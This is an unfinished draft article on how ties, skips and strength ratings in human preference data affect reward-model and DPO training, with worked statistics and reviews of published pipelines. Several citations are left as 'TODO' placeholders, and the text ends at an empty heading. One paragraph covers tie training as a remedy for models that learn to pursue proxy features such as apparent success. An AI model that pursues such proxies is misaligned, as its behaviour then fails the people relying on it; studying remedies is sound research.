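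The HelpSteer2 results were similar but a little less stark, at 72.2% for diverging pairs and 75.1% for agreed ones with majority labels. Model annotators had the same problem. On MultiPref, a model annotator picked a winner for 73.8% of diverging pairs, 73.1% of agreed pairs and 42.6% of agreed ties. Replacing people with a model annotator could therefore hide disagreement that a group of human annotators would have revealed.

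### Reward models that predict disagreement

The same researchers tried to fix this by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, with a wider range where annotators were likely to disagree. They tested how often a model ranked a strongly divided pair as more divisive than another pair. On MultiPref, their model did so 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model trained on majority labels and 50% for guessing. Their model would still miss many divided pairs, but it was as accurate as the standard model at predicting which response people preferred.

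That model describes the scores for a response with a bell curve, which has one peak. The later paper *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' disagreements are often clustered or polarized instead of scattered around an average, which suggests that a bell curve is often the wrong shape. Its reward model can predict several peaks, and does so more often for responses that people disagree about more.

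Two camps would produce two peaks in the ratings. Shared indifference is an unlikely explanation for those peaks, because most people should then rate the responses alike. The peaks are weaker evidence against wavering, because one person could rate a response highly one day and poorly the next.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps the bell curve but changes the labels. It trains on the proportion of annotators who preferred each response, using MultiPref, both HelpSteer preference datasets and PersonalLLM. This preserves the difference between a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote. But a 50% proportion can come from two opposing camps or from annotators choosing at random, and the model can't learn which from the proportion alone.

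*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models are too sensitive to small differences between responses. Because they score each response on a continuous scale, they almost always rank one above the other, even when both are equally good. The best models agree with the annotated preference 94% of the time on RewardBench, a widely used test, and 84% on its successor. But both tests consist mostly of pairs with a known winner, though the newer one has a section on ties. A reward model can therefore score very well on them and still be poor at identifying when people would have no preference.

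## What happens to ties, skips and strength ratings in training?

Developers who collect ties, skips and weak preferences usually delete them before training. Developers who keep them must convert each one into a number that the training loss can use, and that number changes how far apart the reward model scores the two responses.

Christiano and colleagues kept their ties, counting each as half a vote for either clip, and left out the pairs that viewers couldn't compare. In their penalty, the target t is 1 if the viewer preferred A, 0 if the viewer preferred B, and ½ for a tie:

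−t log P(A) − (1 − t) log P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the Bradley-Terry probabilities that A and B win. A target of 1 or 0 removes one of the two terms and leaves the ordinary penalty for a choice.

The researchers also used a simulated annotator that compared the clips' game scores. It often reported ties in Atari games where points are rare, because both clips scored zero. The researchers noted that ties still gave the reward model significant information "as long as they are not too common". A tie shows only that the reward model should score two clips equally, so the model could fit a dataset of only ties by giving every clip the same score.

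### Dropping the tie

The effect of each treatment is easiest to see on a pair whose true score gap is known. Suppose A's true score is ln 3 (about 1.10) above B's, and a large group of annotators can choose A, B or a tie. If their answers follow the Rao-Kupper model, an extension of Bradley-Terry described below, with its tie parameter set to 2, then 60% choose A, 26% choose a tie and 14% choose B.

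If the developer drops the ties, A has 81% of the remaining votes. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A a lead of 1.44, which is about 30% too large.

This happens because the tie button removes a larger share of the weaker response's votes. Without the button, a gap of 1.10 would give A 75% of the votes and B 25%. Adding it removes a fifth of A's votes but more than two-fifths of B's, because most of B's votes come from people who saw only a small difference in its favor. By discarding the ties, the developer also discards evidence that the two responses are close.

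### Naming a winner anyway

A developer who needs a winner for every pair can break ties at random. In the example, splitting the ties evenly gives A 73% of the votes and B 27%, for a fitted gap of 0.99. A forced choice produces the same result if annotators who see no difference choose at random.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proved that forcing a choice shrinks the gap in this way for any pair. If d is the true gap and θ is the tie parameter, then

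fitted gap = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^−d) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^−d)]

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the gap but never changes which response is ahead. Its size is at most log[(1 + θ²)/2θ], which is 0.22 when θ is 2. The bias is therefore proportionally largest for close pairs. Small gaps shrink by about 11% when θ is 2 and 44% when θ is 5.

Liu and colleagues propose correcting the error by subtracting the bias. This works on a gap that has already been fitted. In the example, the bias is −0.11, so subtracting it turns 0.99 into 1.10. But they subtract it from the model's current gap during training, before computing the standard penalty, which appears to shift the result in the wrong direction. Training would stop when the adjusted gap reached 0.99, leaving the model's own gap at about 0.89. Adding the bias during training instead would give the right answer.

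The proof assumes a fair coin. If annotators instead follow a rule such as NVIDIA's, to prefer the shorter of two tied responses, every tie goes to the same response. The fitted gap is then 1.79 if A is shorter and 0.41 if B is. A forced choice can therefore exaggerate the gap as well as shrink it.

Some datasets contain winners that no annotator chose. *TODO* gives an example from a widely used version of UltraFeedback. The prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both responses correctly say ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5, but the dataset stores one as chosen and the other as rejected. The "chosen" response ends with "Confidence: 95%". Training on this pair pushes the model slightly toward adding confidence figures, although GPT-4's scores showed no preference for them.

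### A target of one half

Christiano and colleagues' target of ½ does not record a tie as a win for either option. Over many votes, it gives the same fitted gap as random assignment, 0.99, because half-votes add up to the same totals as coin flips. The two methods differ on individual records, which matters because most pairs have only a few labels.

Training adjusts the scores in small steps, whose size depends on the gradient (slope) of the penalty. Each step changes the gap between A's and B's scores in proportion to t − P(A). If the scores are equal, P(A) is ½, so a tie (t = ½) leaves them unchanged, while a randomly chosen winner gives a value of ½ in an arbitrary direction and moves them apart. If the model already scores A 2 points higher, P(A) is 88%, and a tie narrows the gap in proportion to 0.38.

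A developer can also use targets between these values. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) kept the same penalty but allowed any target from 0 to 1, so that an annotator could report a weak preference. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a similar method by Lee and colleagues, who used preference probabilities as targets.

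Training on a graded target treats preference strength as if it were probability. A target of 0.6 for A trains the reward model to predict that B wins 40% of the time. This is reasonable if four in ten annotators chose B. But if A is only slightly better because B has a spelling mistake, nearly everyone may prefer A, and a target of 0.6 would be too low even though the preference is weak.

Cao and colleagues tested their idea on simulated preferences. Their formula is flawed because it sets the target from the better clip's reward alone and ignores the difference between the two clips. On their scale from 0 to 1, clips with rewards of 0.90 and 0.89 get a target of 0.95, a strong preference, while clips with rewards of 0.30 and 0 get only 0.65. They also describe 0.5 both as "cannot judge" and as no difference, which merges two answers that Christiano and colleagues kept separate.

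### Adding a margin for strength

*Llama 2* used strength ratings in another way. Meta subtracted a margin, m, from the chosen response's lead, d, before computing the penalty:

−log σ(d − m), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The researchers tried two sets of margins:

| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
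| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 |

With the large margin, a "significantly better" response must score 3 points higher than the other response before its penalty falls to that of an ordinary choice between responses with equal scores. Training therefore keeps widening the score gap for longer in pairs with this rating.

A margin of 0 restores the standard penalty for the bottom rating, so an unsure annotator's forced choice still counts as a full preference. Meta found that the share of these ratings rose dramatically over 14 weekly batches, as its models improved and their responses became harder to tell apart. A growing share of the data may therefore have come from annotators with no preference.

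Margins also widen the gap between scores when annotators disagree. Suppose three-quarters of annotators say A is "better" and a quarter say B is "better". The standard penalty puts A's score 1.10 above B's, but adding a margin of 2 to every vote raises the gap to 2.71. Meta saw a similar effect in its reward model, whose scores became more extreme and split into two clusters. Its researchers warned that this could affect the next stage of training, which can be sensitive to shifts in the reward distribution.

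For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the penalty by the strength rating, so a "much better" vote counts as much as three "slightly better" votes. This method doesn't require a minimum gap. In the example above, every vote has the same strength, so the fitted gap stays at 1.10.

Both methods rely on annotators to use the scale in the same way, but one may choose "better" where another would choose "slightly better". *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids the scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger, and works out the margins from the answers. GPT-4.1 made these judgments, and its instructions give the example of a request for a poem about dogs. A preference for a poem about a dog over one about a cat should count as stronger than a preference between two similar poems about dogs.

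Meta later dropped the margin because its benefits diminished as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Skywork-Reward* (2024) also kept the plain Bradley-Terry penalty, which had the best average score among the variants compared. Other methods still use margins, and Lambert lists several related to DPO that use the difference between two reward scores in a similar way.

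### Counting the tie as a third outcome

All of these treatments fit ties or strength ratings into a formula with two outcomes. Statisticians had developed formulas with three outcomes by 1970. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two best known.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge can't perceive small differences and calls a tie when the difference falls below a threshold. If A has score a and B has score b, their model gives

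P(A wins) = e^a / (e^a + θe^b)

P(B wins) = e^b / (e^b + θe^a)

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. The threshold is ln θ, and when θ is 1 there are no ties and the model is the same as Bradley-Terry. In the example, e^a is 3 times e^b and θ is 2, so A wins with probability 3/(3 + 2) = 60%, B wins with probability 1/(1 + 6) = 14%, and 26% is left for ties.

The formula for A's win can also be written as σ(d − ln θ). This is Llama 2's formula with a margin of ln θ, so using a fixed margin amounts to using the Rao-Kupper model for wins while ignoring its ties. The ties keep the gap from growing too large. If the developer in the example drops the ties and gives every remaining vote a margin of ln 2, the fitted gap is 1.95. Putting the ties back, with their own penalty, lowers it to the true 1.10.

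Roger Davidson (1970) started from a different principle. He wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to depend only on their scores, as it does in Bradley-Terry, whether or not people can call a tie. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. With ν as the tie parameter,

P(A wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + 2ν√(e^a e^b))

P(tie) = 2ν√(e^a e^b) / (e^a + e^b + 2ν√(e^a e^b))

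Whether dropping ties does any harm depends on which of the two models annotators follow. Under Davidson's model, the ratio of wins is correct without the ties, so a developer can drop every tie and still recover the true gap. The table shows the gap each treatment would produce if annotators followed each model. The true gap is 1.10 in both columns, and both tie parameters are set so that two equal responses would tie a third of the time.

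| Treatment of ties | Annotators follow Rao-Kupper | Annotators follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| Split them evenly, or use a target of ½ | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Give them all to A | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Give them all to B | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Drop them and add a margin of ln 2 | 1.95 | 1.54 |
| Fit the Rao-Kupper model | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| Fit the Davidson model | 1.50 | 1.10 |

Using a formula with three outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee a better result. If annotators behave as Rao and Kupper assumed but the developer fits Davidson's model, the error is slightly larger than if the developer had dropped the ties. Splitting ties evenly shrinks the gap in both columns.

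A developer could in principle find out which model is closer by collecting votes on three responses, but the predictions differ so little that it would take thousands of votes. Suppose A leads B by 1.10 and B leads C by 1.10. With ties removed, the odds multiply under Davidson's model, so if each response beats the next by 3 to 1, A should beat C by 9 to 1. Under Rao-Kupper, with θ at 2, the odds are 4.2 to 1 for each neighboring pair and 15.5 to 1 for A against C, slightly below the 17.6 to 1 that multiplying would give.

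### Choosing the tie parameter

The developer also has to choose the probability that two equally good responses tie, which is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) under Rao-Kupper. Chen and colleagues assumed 50%, which makes θ 3. *TODO* uses a value equivalent to a θ of about 1.65, or 24%, after finding that its results changed little within a reasonable range. Liu and colleagues tried θ values of 2, 5 and 10 and chose 5, or 67%, because it gave the best accuracy on their test set.

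None of these projects set the parameter based on how often human annotators called a tie, and the wrong value can undo much of the benefit. In the example, fitting Rao-Kupper with θ at 3 instead of 2 gives a gap of 1.38, which is almost as far off as the gap from dropping the ties.

Liu and colleagues' data suggest that θ = 5 is too high for the annotators they used. They had two language models label ties in Anthropic's dataset of over 160,000 comparisons. Llama 3 labeled 847 comparisons as ties (about 0.5%), and Qwen2 labeled 3,553 (about 2%). The paper also cites estimates that put the score gap between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of this dataset. If θ were 5, even the pairs with the largest gap in that range would tie about 20% of the time, so at least 16% of the dataset should be ties. Either the models label far fewer ties than people would, or θ is too large.

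### Ties in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, so a tie has to act on the language model itself. The method measures each response's score by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was. The gap between A and B is

d = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is a scaling constant.

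A gap of zero means that training has left the ratio between the model's probabilities of writing A and B unchanged, not that the two are equally likely. If the starting model was four times as likely to write B as A, a tie favors keeping that ratio. Chen and colleagues give this as the likely explanation for why adding ties kept the trained model closer to the starting one in their experiments.

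Chen and colleagues built two versions of DPO, one with each three-outcome formula. *TODO* also uses the Rao-Kupper version, with a different tie parameter. In all three, a win for A widens the gap and a tie pulls it toward zero. The table shows how strongly a single record pushes the gap, using Chen and colleagues' tie parameters. A negative number means the record narrows A's lead.

| How the developer handles a tied pair | Push when the gap is 0 | Push when A leads by 2 |
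|---|---|---|
| Drops it | 0 | 0 |
| Stores it as a win for A | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Uses a target of ½ | 0 | −0.38 |
| Uses the Davidson version | 0 | −0.23 |
| Uses the Rao-Kupper version | 0 | −0.67 |

Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary DPO with ties treated as wins. For each sentence, they generated 32 translations and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the slightly higher-scoring translation counted as the winner. Training hardly changed the gaps for tied pairs and widened those for clear pairs much less than usual. The winners of tied pairs were probably close to arbitrary, so their effects on the model would have largely canceled out. Translation quality also fell, but it did not fall with the two versions that model ties.

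The tied pairs in this experiment came from a scoring program. For a second task, summarization, the researchers trained a model with DPO and labeled as ties the pairs of summaries with the smallest difference in that model's scores. These ties show how the formulas behave on close pairs, but a person who clicks "tie" may be tired, torn between two qualities or unable to check a fact. In those cases, training a model to score the two responses closer together could be a mistake.

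Leaving ties out can also cause problems. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models to judge generated video, argues that a reward model trained only on winners and losers learns to make the gap between their scores as large as possible. The reward model may then give very high scores to a few unusual videos, and a video generator trained on those scores will learn to produce more such videos even if people don't like them. *SoliReward* adds tied pairs to keep the scores within bounds.

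### When skips are not random

None of these formulas can use a skip, so nearly every project leaves skipped answers out. Giving them a target of ½ would add false information, because an annotator who declines to judge a pair has not said that the scores are close. If skips are spread evenly, leaving them out only makes the dataset smaller, but if they are concentrated in certain topics or among certain annotators, the remaining data misrepresents what people wanted.

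Skips can change the mix of topics in the training data. If a developer seeks one label for each of 500 pairs on everyday subjects and 500 on law, and annotators skip 10% of the everyday pairs and 60% of the legal ones, 450 and 200 remain. Law falls from half of the data to less than a third, so the reward model has fewer examples of the subject that annotators found harder. Where the guidelines require a skip, as HelpSteer3-Preference's do for requests for medical, legal or financial advice, the topic should be almost absent from the data. The reward model will still score legal responses, but the scores will depend on what it learned from other subjects.

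Skips that vary between annotators can reverse a result. Suppose 40 lawyers and 60 laypeople compare a detailed legal explanation with a plain one. Three-quarters of the lawyers prefer the detailed explanation and three-quarters of the laypeople prefer the plain one:

| | Prefer detailed | Prefer plain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 45 | 55 |
| 10% of lawyers and 60% of laypeople skip | 33 | 27 |
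| The same answers, weighted to make up for the skips | 45 | 55 |

The detailed explanation now wins, even though nobody changed their mind. The developer can correct this by counting each remaining layperson 2.5 times and each remaining lawyer 1.1 times. This requires a record of who skipped what, and it assumes that the people who skipped would have answered like the others in their group. Berinsky's work on school integration shows that this assumption can fail badly when people skip because of their opinions.

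Weighting can't help with pairs that everyone skipped. The developer has to find annotators who can judge them or accept that the reward model will be trained without preference labels for them.

### What developers report discarding

Published pipelines have discarded ties and weak preferences since the early days of training chatbots on human feedback. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept a comparison only if the annotator's preference was stronger than the weakest level on the scale, and they weighted the remaining comparisons equally. Fairly mild preferences therefore stayed in and counted as much as strong ones. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies document their data, wrongly interprets the rule as requiring the preferred response to be considerably better.

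Llama 3's filter was stricter. Annotators could rate a response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than the other, and Meta trained only on the top two ratings. Meta also dropped the mention of being unsure from Llama 2's lowest rating, so Llama 3's annotators had no way to report doubt.

Other developers avoid creating close pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2 generated several responses, had a reward model score them, and trained on the highest and lowest. With this method, no annotator has to mark a tie, but the language model isn't trained on pairs of responses that are about equally good.

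HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option, but Wang and colleagues excluded 22% of its samples because the combined label rounded to zero. They had already removed the 10% of tasks where the three most similar answers were more than two points apart. Because the scale also had no zero, three remaining answers could round to zero only if all three annotators chose "slightly better" and split two to one over which response was better. Each excluded sample with three answers therefore had a narrow majority, which a training target of two-thirds would have preserved.

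The same filter misses many real ties. When annotators see no difference and pick a "slightly better" option at random, they sometimes agree by chance. With five such annotators, the three most similar answers always match. Those pairs go into training as preferences.

Wang and colleagues followed the same rule for HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025. They included samples labeled zero in the release but did not train their reward models on them. The rule probably removes a larger share of the multilingual data, where labels cluster around zero.

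Researchers who study preference strength also discard ties. *ResponseRank* ignored MultiPref's ties, which made up 26% of the labels, in both training and testing.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) discarded 2,380 of 3,600 possible pairs as ties and kept 1,220. The pairs came from four language models answering 100 questions, each with six different sets of documents. The researchers wanted a reward model that favors answers supported by the documents provided, and favors declining to answer when the documents are insufficient.

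A rule assigned those ties by comparing labels that a model annotator had given each answer separately. When the documents contained the answer, the rule compared whether the responses attempted an answer, stayed faithful to the documents, were correct and were complete, in that order, and the first difference decided the winner. When the documents were insufficient, the rule checked only whether the model had declined to answer, so two responses tied if both declined or both invented an answer. The ties between refusals could have taught the reward model to give correct refusals similar scores, even when their wording differed.

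Meta doesn't report what share of Llama 3's comparisons its filter discarded, and Anthropic gives no count for its filter either. Meta's share could be large, because annotators had chosen "negligibly better / unsure" much more often as Llama 2 improved, and Llama 3's DPO training relied mainly on the most recent batches. NVIDIA reports how many HelpSteer2-Preference samples had a label of zero, but not how often individual annotators skipped a task or on which subjects. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the missing answers were spread evenly or came mostly from particular topics and people.

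## Does training on ties and strength ratings give better models?

Training on ties sometimes gives slightly better models if the training formula can represent a tie. Plain DPO, which has to treat one of two tied responses as the winner, often produces worse models when ties are added. In almost all of these experiments, the ties came from equal scores, a model or a simulation, so the results show little about what happens when a person with a weak preference clicks "tie". Methods that use strength ratings as margins beat plain DPO in some tests and lose to it in others.

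### Plain DPO with tied pairs

The clearest negative result comes from translation and summarization experiments by Chen and colleagues. They added ties to a set of clear pairs and recorded each tie as a win for one response. Ties made up half of the resulting translation data and about 15% of the summarization data. The best models were all trained without ties, although the models trained with ties had more data.

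In the summarization data, people had picked a winner in every pair, including the 14,000 pairs that the researchers labeled as ties because their model scores were close. Training without these pairs produced better summaries, according to an automatic judge that compared them with human-written ones. Some of the pairs may have recorded weak but real preferences, and an average win rate wouldn't show that these were lost.

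The Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas avoided this harm. In the version published in 2025, Chen and colleagues also report that the formulas beat plain DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

Plain DPO can benefit from deliberately constructed ties. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about a 2026 paper, discusses features that usually accompany good behavior but don't make it good, such as apparent success. A model that learns to pursue such a feature may behave badly when the feature and good behavior no longer occur together. The proposed remedy is to add pairs of equally good options that differ in these features, and to choose the winners at random. The features then don't predict the winner in these pairs, so the model relies on them less. The researchers tested this on a small Llama model that chose between two hotels for a user.

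The benefit depends on how well people can recognize equal quality. In a comment on the post, one of its authors accepts that if ties reflect only what looks good after careful inspection, the method can't correct errors that people still miss. It can still reduce reliance on features that fool a hasty judge. These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who tested models on the kind of task they were trained for, because training on ties could make a model slightly worse at familiar tasks and more reliable on unfamiliar ones.

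Close pairs can also be useful when their labels are reliable. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found that labeling pairs with a small score gap was generally better than labeling random pairs or those with a large gap. *From Individual to Common* (2026) reports that models trained on subtly different responses outperformed models trained on pairs that differed obviously in quality. Preferences shared by several judges were especially efficient training data. If a tie button makes annotators stop reporting slight preferences, the developer may lose some of the most useful labels.

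### Ties as a third outcome in DPO

*TODO* compares its tie-aware version of DPO with standard DPO. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties, meaning that GPT-4 gave both responses the same score. The total was fixed, so each tie replaced a pair with a preference.

Adding ties to the training data did not consistently raise scores on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo grades answers to open-ended questions. Mistral's score fell steadily from 6.74 without ties to 6.24 with 30% ties. Llama's rose from 6.74 to 6.91 with 20% ties, then dropped to 6.69 with 30%. The tie-aware method beat plain DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but in two of those seven the training data contained no ties.

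The pattern is similar across six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Without ties, Mistral averaged 71.0 with the tie-aware method and 66.2 with plain DPO. Adding ties raised the tie-aware average by at most 0.15 points, so most of the advantage probably comes from the margin the formula adds to every win. Llama's best average was 71.13, barely above the 71.06 it had before preference training.

In a separate comparison that included ties from people, the researchers trained Mistral on votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors had marked 17% of the selected pairs as ties, and on UltraFeedback with 20% ties. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model favors the preferred response.

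| Training data | Method | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties | MT-Bench without ties | MT-Bench with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (equal GPT-4 scores) | Plain DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 5.94 | 5.55 |
| UltraFeedback (equal GPT-4 scores) | Tie-aware | 77.2% | 76.4% | 5.85 | 5.96 |
| Arena (visitors' votes) | Plain DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% | 5.50 | 5.71 |
| Arena (visitors' votes) | Tie-aware | 76.8% | 78.5% | 5.52 | 5.83 |

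The tie-aware method improved on both measures only when people had supplied the ties. This is the best evidence here that human ties are worth keeping, but it comes from one model and one dataset. The accuracy gain is 1.7 points, or 25 of the 1,500 test pairs. Plain DPO's MT-Bench score also rose with Arena's ties, so some of the gain on that test may not come from the tie-aware formula.

The MT-Bench scores also vary between experiments. Plain DPO on UltraFeedback without ties scored 6.46 in the main experiment and 5.94 in this one. That difference is larger than any between the two methods. Adding 20% ties lowered the tie-aware model's score in the main experiment but raised it in this one.

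None of this shows whether the models learned to recognize a tie. The researchers removed tied pairs from their own test set. With the tie parameter they chose, two responses with equal scores each have a 38% chance of winning, which leaves a 24% chance of a tie. The chance of a tie falls as the scores move apart, so the model never rates a tie as the most likely outcome.

### When graded labels match the population

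Counting a tie as half a vote for each response is simpler than adding a third outcome. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, found that this and other graded labels are safe to use when the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers response A. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, the condition holds when 60% of annotators choose A and 40% choose a tie, because 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8.

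The researchers compare this with a competition to guess an ox's weight. Many of the 787 guesses were far off, but they averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

For an interface with a tie button, the condition means that people who click "tie" would have split evenly if forced to pick a winner. This can fail when preferences are weak. Suppose 80 of 100 people prefer A and 20 prefer B, but 30 of A's supporters and 10 of B's have only a slight preference and click "tie". The votes are then 50 for A, 10 for B and 40 ties, so the average label is 0.7 instead of 0.8. A reward model trained on these labels would score A 0.85 above B instead of 1.39.

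If the condition holds, graded labels contain less random noise. When 80% of people prefer A, a single forced choice has a variance of 0.16 around the true value of 0.8. With the 60–40 mixture of wins and ties, the variance is 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues proved that such labels are never worse than forced choices on a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise.

One proposed way to help real labels meet the condition is to tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. But this asks annotators to predict other people's choices rather than report their own. It also shares the weakness of other graded targets, which treat strength of preference as if it were agreement.

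The researchers used a large reward model's preference probabilities to generate labels that met the condition by design, so the experiments don't test whether human labels meet it. The researchers trained two small reward models on the generated labels, averaging results over five runs for each type of label.

| Label | Llama 1B, similar pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, similar pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
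|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Finer labels hardly helped on pairs similar to the training data, but they raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3 to 5 points. The large reward model that produced the labels ranked first on RewardBench at the time, and finer labels contain more information about its judgments. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying a strong model, and human annotators' ratings wouldn't provide that part.

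In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Llama 1B, similar pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, similar pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

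Replacing some preferences with ties helped a little on similar pairs, but three of the six mixtures of preferences and ties did worse on RewardBench than preferences alone. Training only on ties failed completely, which is consistent with Christiano and colleagues' warning about too many ties.

Ties had a much larger effect on overconfidence. The researchers penalized each model for predicting probabilities far from the large reward model's. Always answering 50% would give a penalty of 0.69. Gemma's penalty was 6.48 when trained without ties and 0.60 when trained with 25% ties. A developer who needs to know how close two responses are could benefit from ties even if accuracy doesn't change.

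### Small annotators with a tie option

Ties can also come from model annotators. *When Labelers Stay Silent*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that many pairs in standard datasets differ by less than the annotator can detect. Its method lets annotators declare a tie, sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad", and uses training formulas designed for them. With this method, labels from small models produced better-aligned models than forced choices from large models or human experts. The paper concludes that accounting for the limits of an annotator's judgment matters more than using a more capable one.

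This comparison alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the small models had a tie option and a training formula that could use it, while the human experts had neither. If experts could also call ties, their labels might be even better. Separating the effect of the annotator from that of the tie option would require comparing small models, large models and experts, each with and without ties.

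Small models can also label well without a tie option. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that Tao and Li (2025) trained a weak model on some labeled pairs and had it label the rest, and that its labels sometimes matched or beat human labels. Tao and Li used ordinary DPO with a winner for every pair. Some of the small models' advantage over people may therefore be unrelated to ties.

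A small model's limits also differ from a person's. If two legal explanations differ only in a subtle error, a lawyer may firmly prefer one where a small model labels them a tie. Training on that tie would push the explanations' scores closer together and erase a preference that an expert could have supplied.

### Ties that the training method infers

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) does not use a tie option. It starts with ordinary DPO, then uses the model being trained to assess each label. It mostly reinforces the label if the model strongly favors the recorded winner, and mostly reverses it if the model strongly favors the loser. If the model favors neither, the method gives more weight to treating the pair as a tie, which pulls the two responses' scores together.

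The method beat plain DPO in 60.5% of comparisons, averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and test. The next-best method averaged 55.5%. A reward model judged most of these comparisons. In a smaller check on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the new method's responses 56.75% of the time on 200 prompts and 61.25% on another 80.

Reversing labels accounts for much more of this improvement than inferring ties does. On four tests with a small model, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons on average. It won 57.6% without the tie option in the formula and 51.6% without the option to reverse labels. On the test with 80 prompts, removing the tie option lowered the result by the equivalent of one win.

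Cho and colleagues also replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs that had equal scores. Their method's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. This shows that their method handles ties better than plain DPO does, but not that ties improve it, because plain DPO may have become worse.

On MultiPref, which has labels from real annotators, the method gave the tie an average weight of 8.1% when annotators agreed on a winner, 9.0% when they preferred different responses and 10.0% when most of them called a tie. These weights are in the right order, but the differences are small. Even for pairs that most annotators called tied, about 90% of the weight went to reinforcing or reversing the label. The weight also rose about as much between agreed and divided pairs as between divided and tied pairs, so it is a poor way to tell a split vote from shared indifference.

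Cho and colleagues warn that the weights guide training but don't prove which pairs are tied. A small score gap can mean that people see no difference, that they disagree, or that the model hasn't learned what they care about. In the last case, the method would weaken a correct label because it is hard for the model to learn.

### Do stronger ratings predict agreement?

Strength ratings are useful only if annotators who say "much better" mean something different from those who say "slightly better". Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on HelpSteer3-Preference. They withheld one annotator's rating of a pair and kept the case only if the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. They then checked whether the withheld rating was more likely to favor that response when the other ratings were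 stronger.

| Average strength of the other ratings (1 = slightly better, 3 = much better) | Withheld ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The top and bottom groups differed by 3.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). The difference was similar, at 4.2 points, in a larger sample from the same dataset.

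But NVIDIA's filtering guarantees perfect agreement in the upper two groups. As with HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed a pair if any two of its three most similar ratings were more than 2 points apart. The scale has no zero, so "better" for A and "slightly better" for B are 3 points apart. The three annotators can therefore disagree about the winner only if they all chose "slightly better" for one response or the other.

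The audit's totals, 7,165 withheld ratings from 2,467 pairs, fit this explanation. A pair contributes three ratings to the audit if all three preferences match, but only the dissenter's if they split two to one. The totals therefore imply 118 split pairs, and the agreement rate in the table's first row, 96.35% of 3,236, also implies 118 disagreements. The whole effect comes from these 118 pairs. Stronger ratings may well predict agreement, but testing this would require the ratings NVIDIA removed.

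Khorasani and colleagues describe other limits. They kept only cases where the remaining annotators agreed, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that annotators always agree on strong preferences. The audit doesn't show that the ratings measure confidence, or that the steps on the scale are equal, so "much better" may not be three times as strong as "slightly better". It also can't distinguish a large difference in quality from a modest one that is easy to see. *ResponseRank* similarly describes agreement between annotators as a noisy and confounded stand-in for strength.

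### Do margins help?

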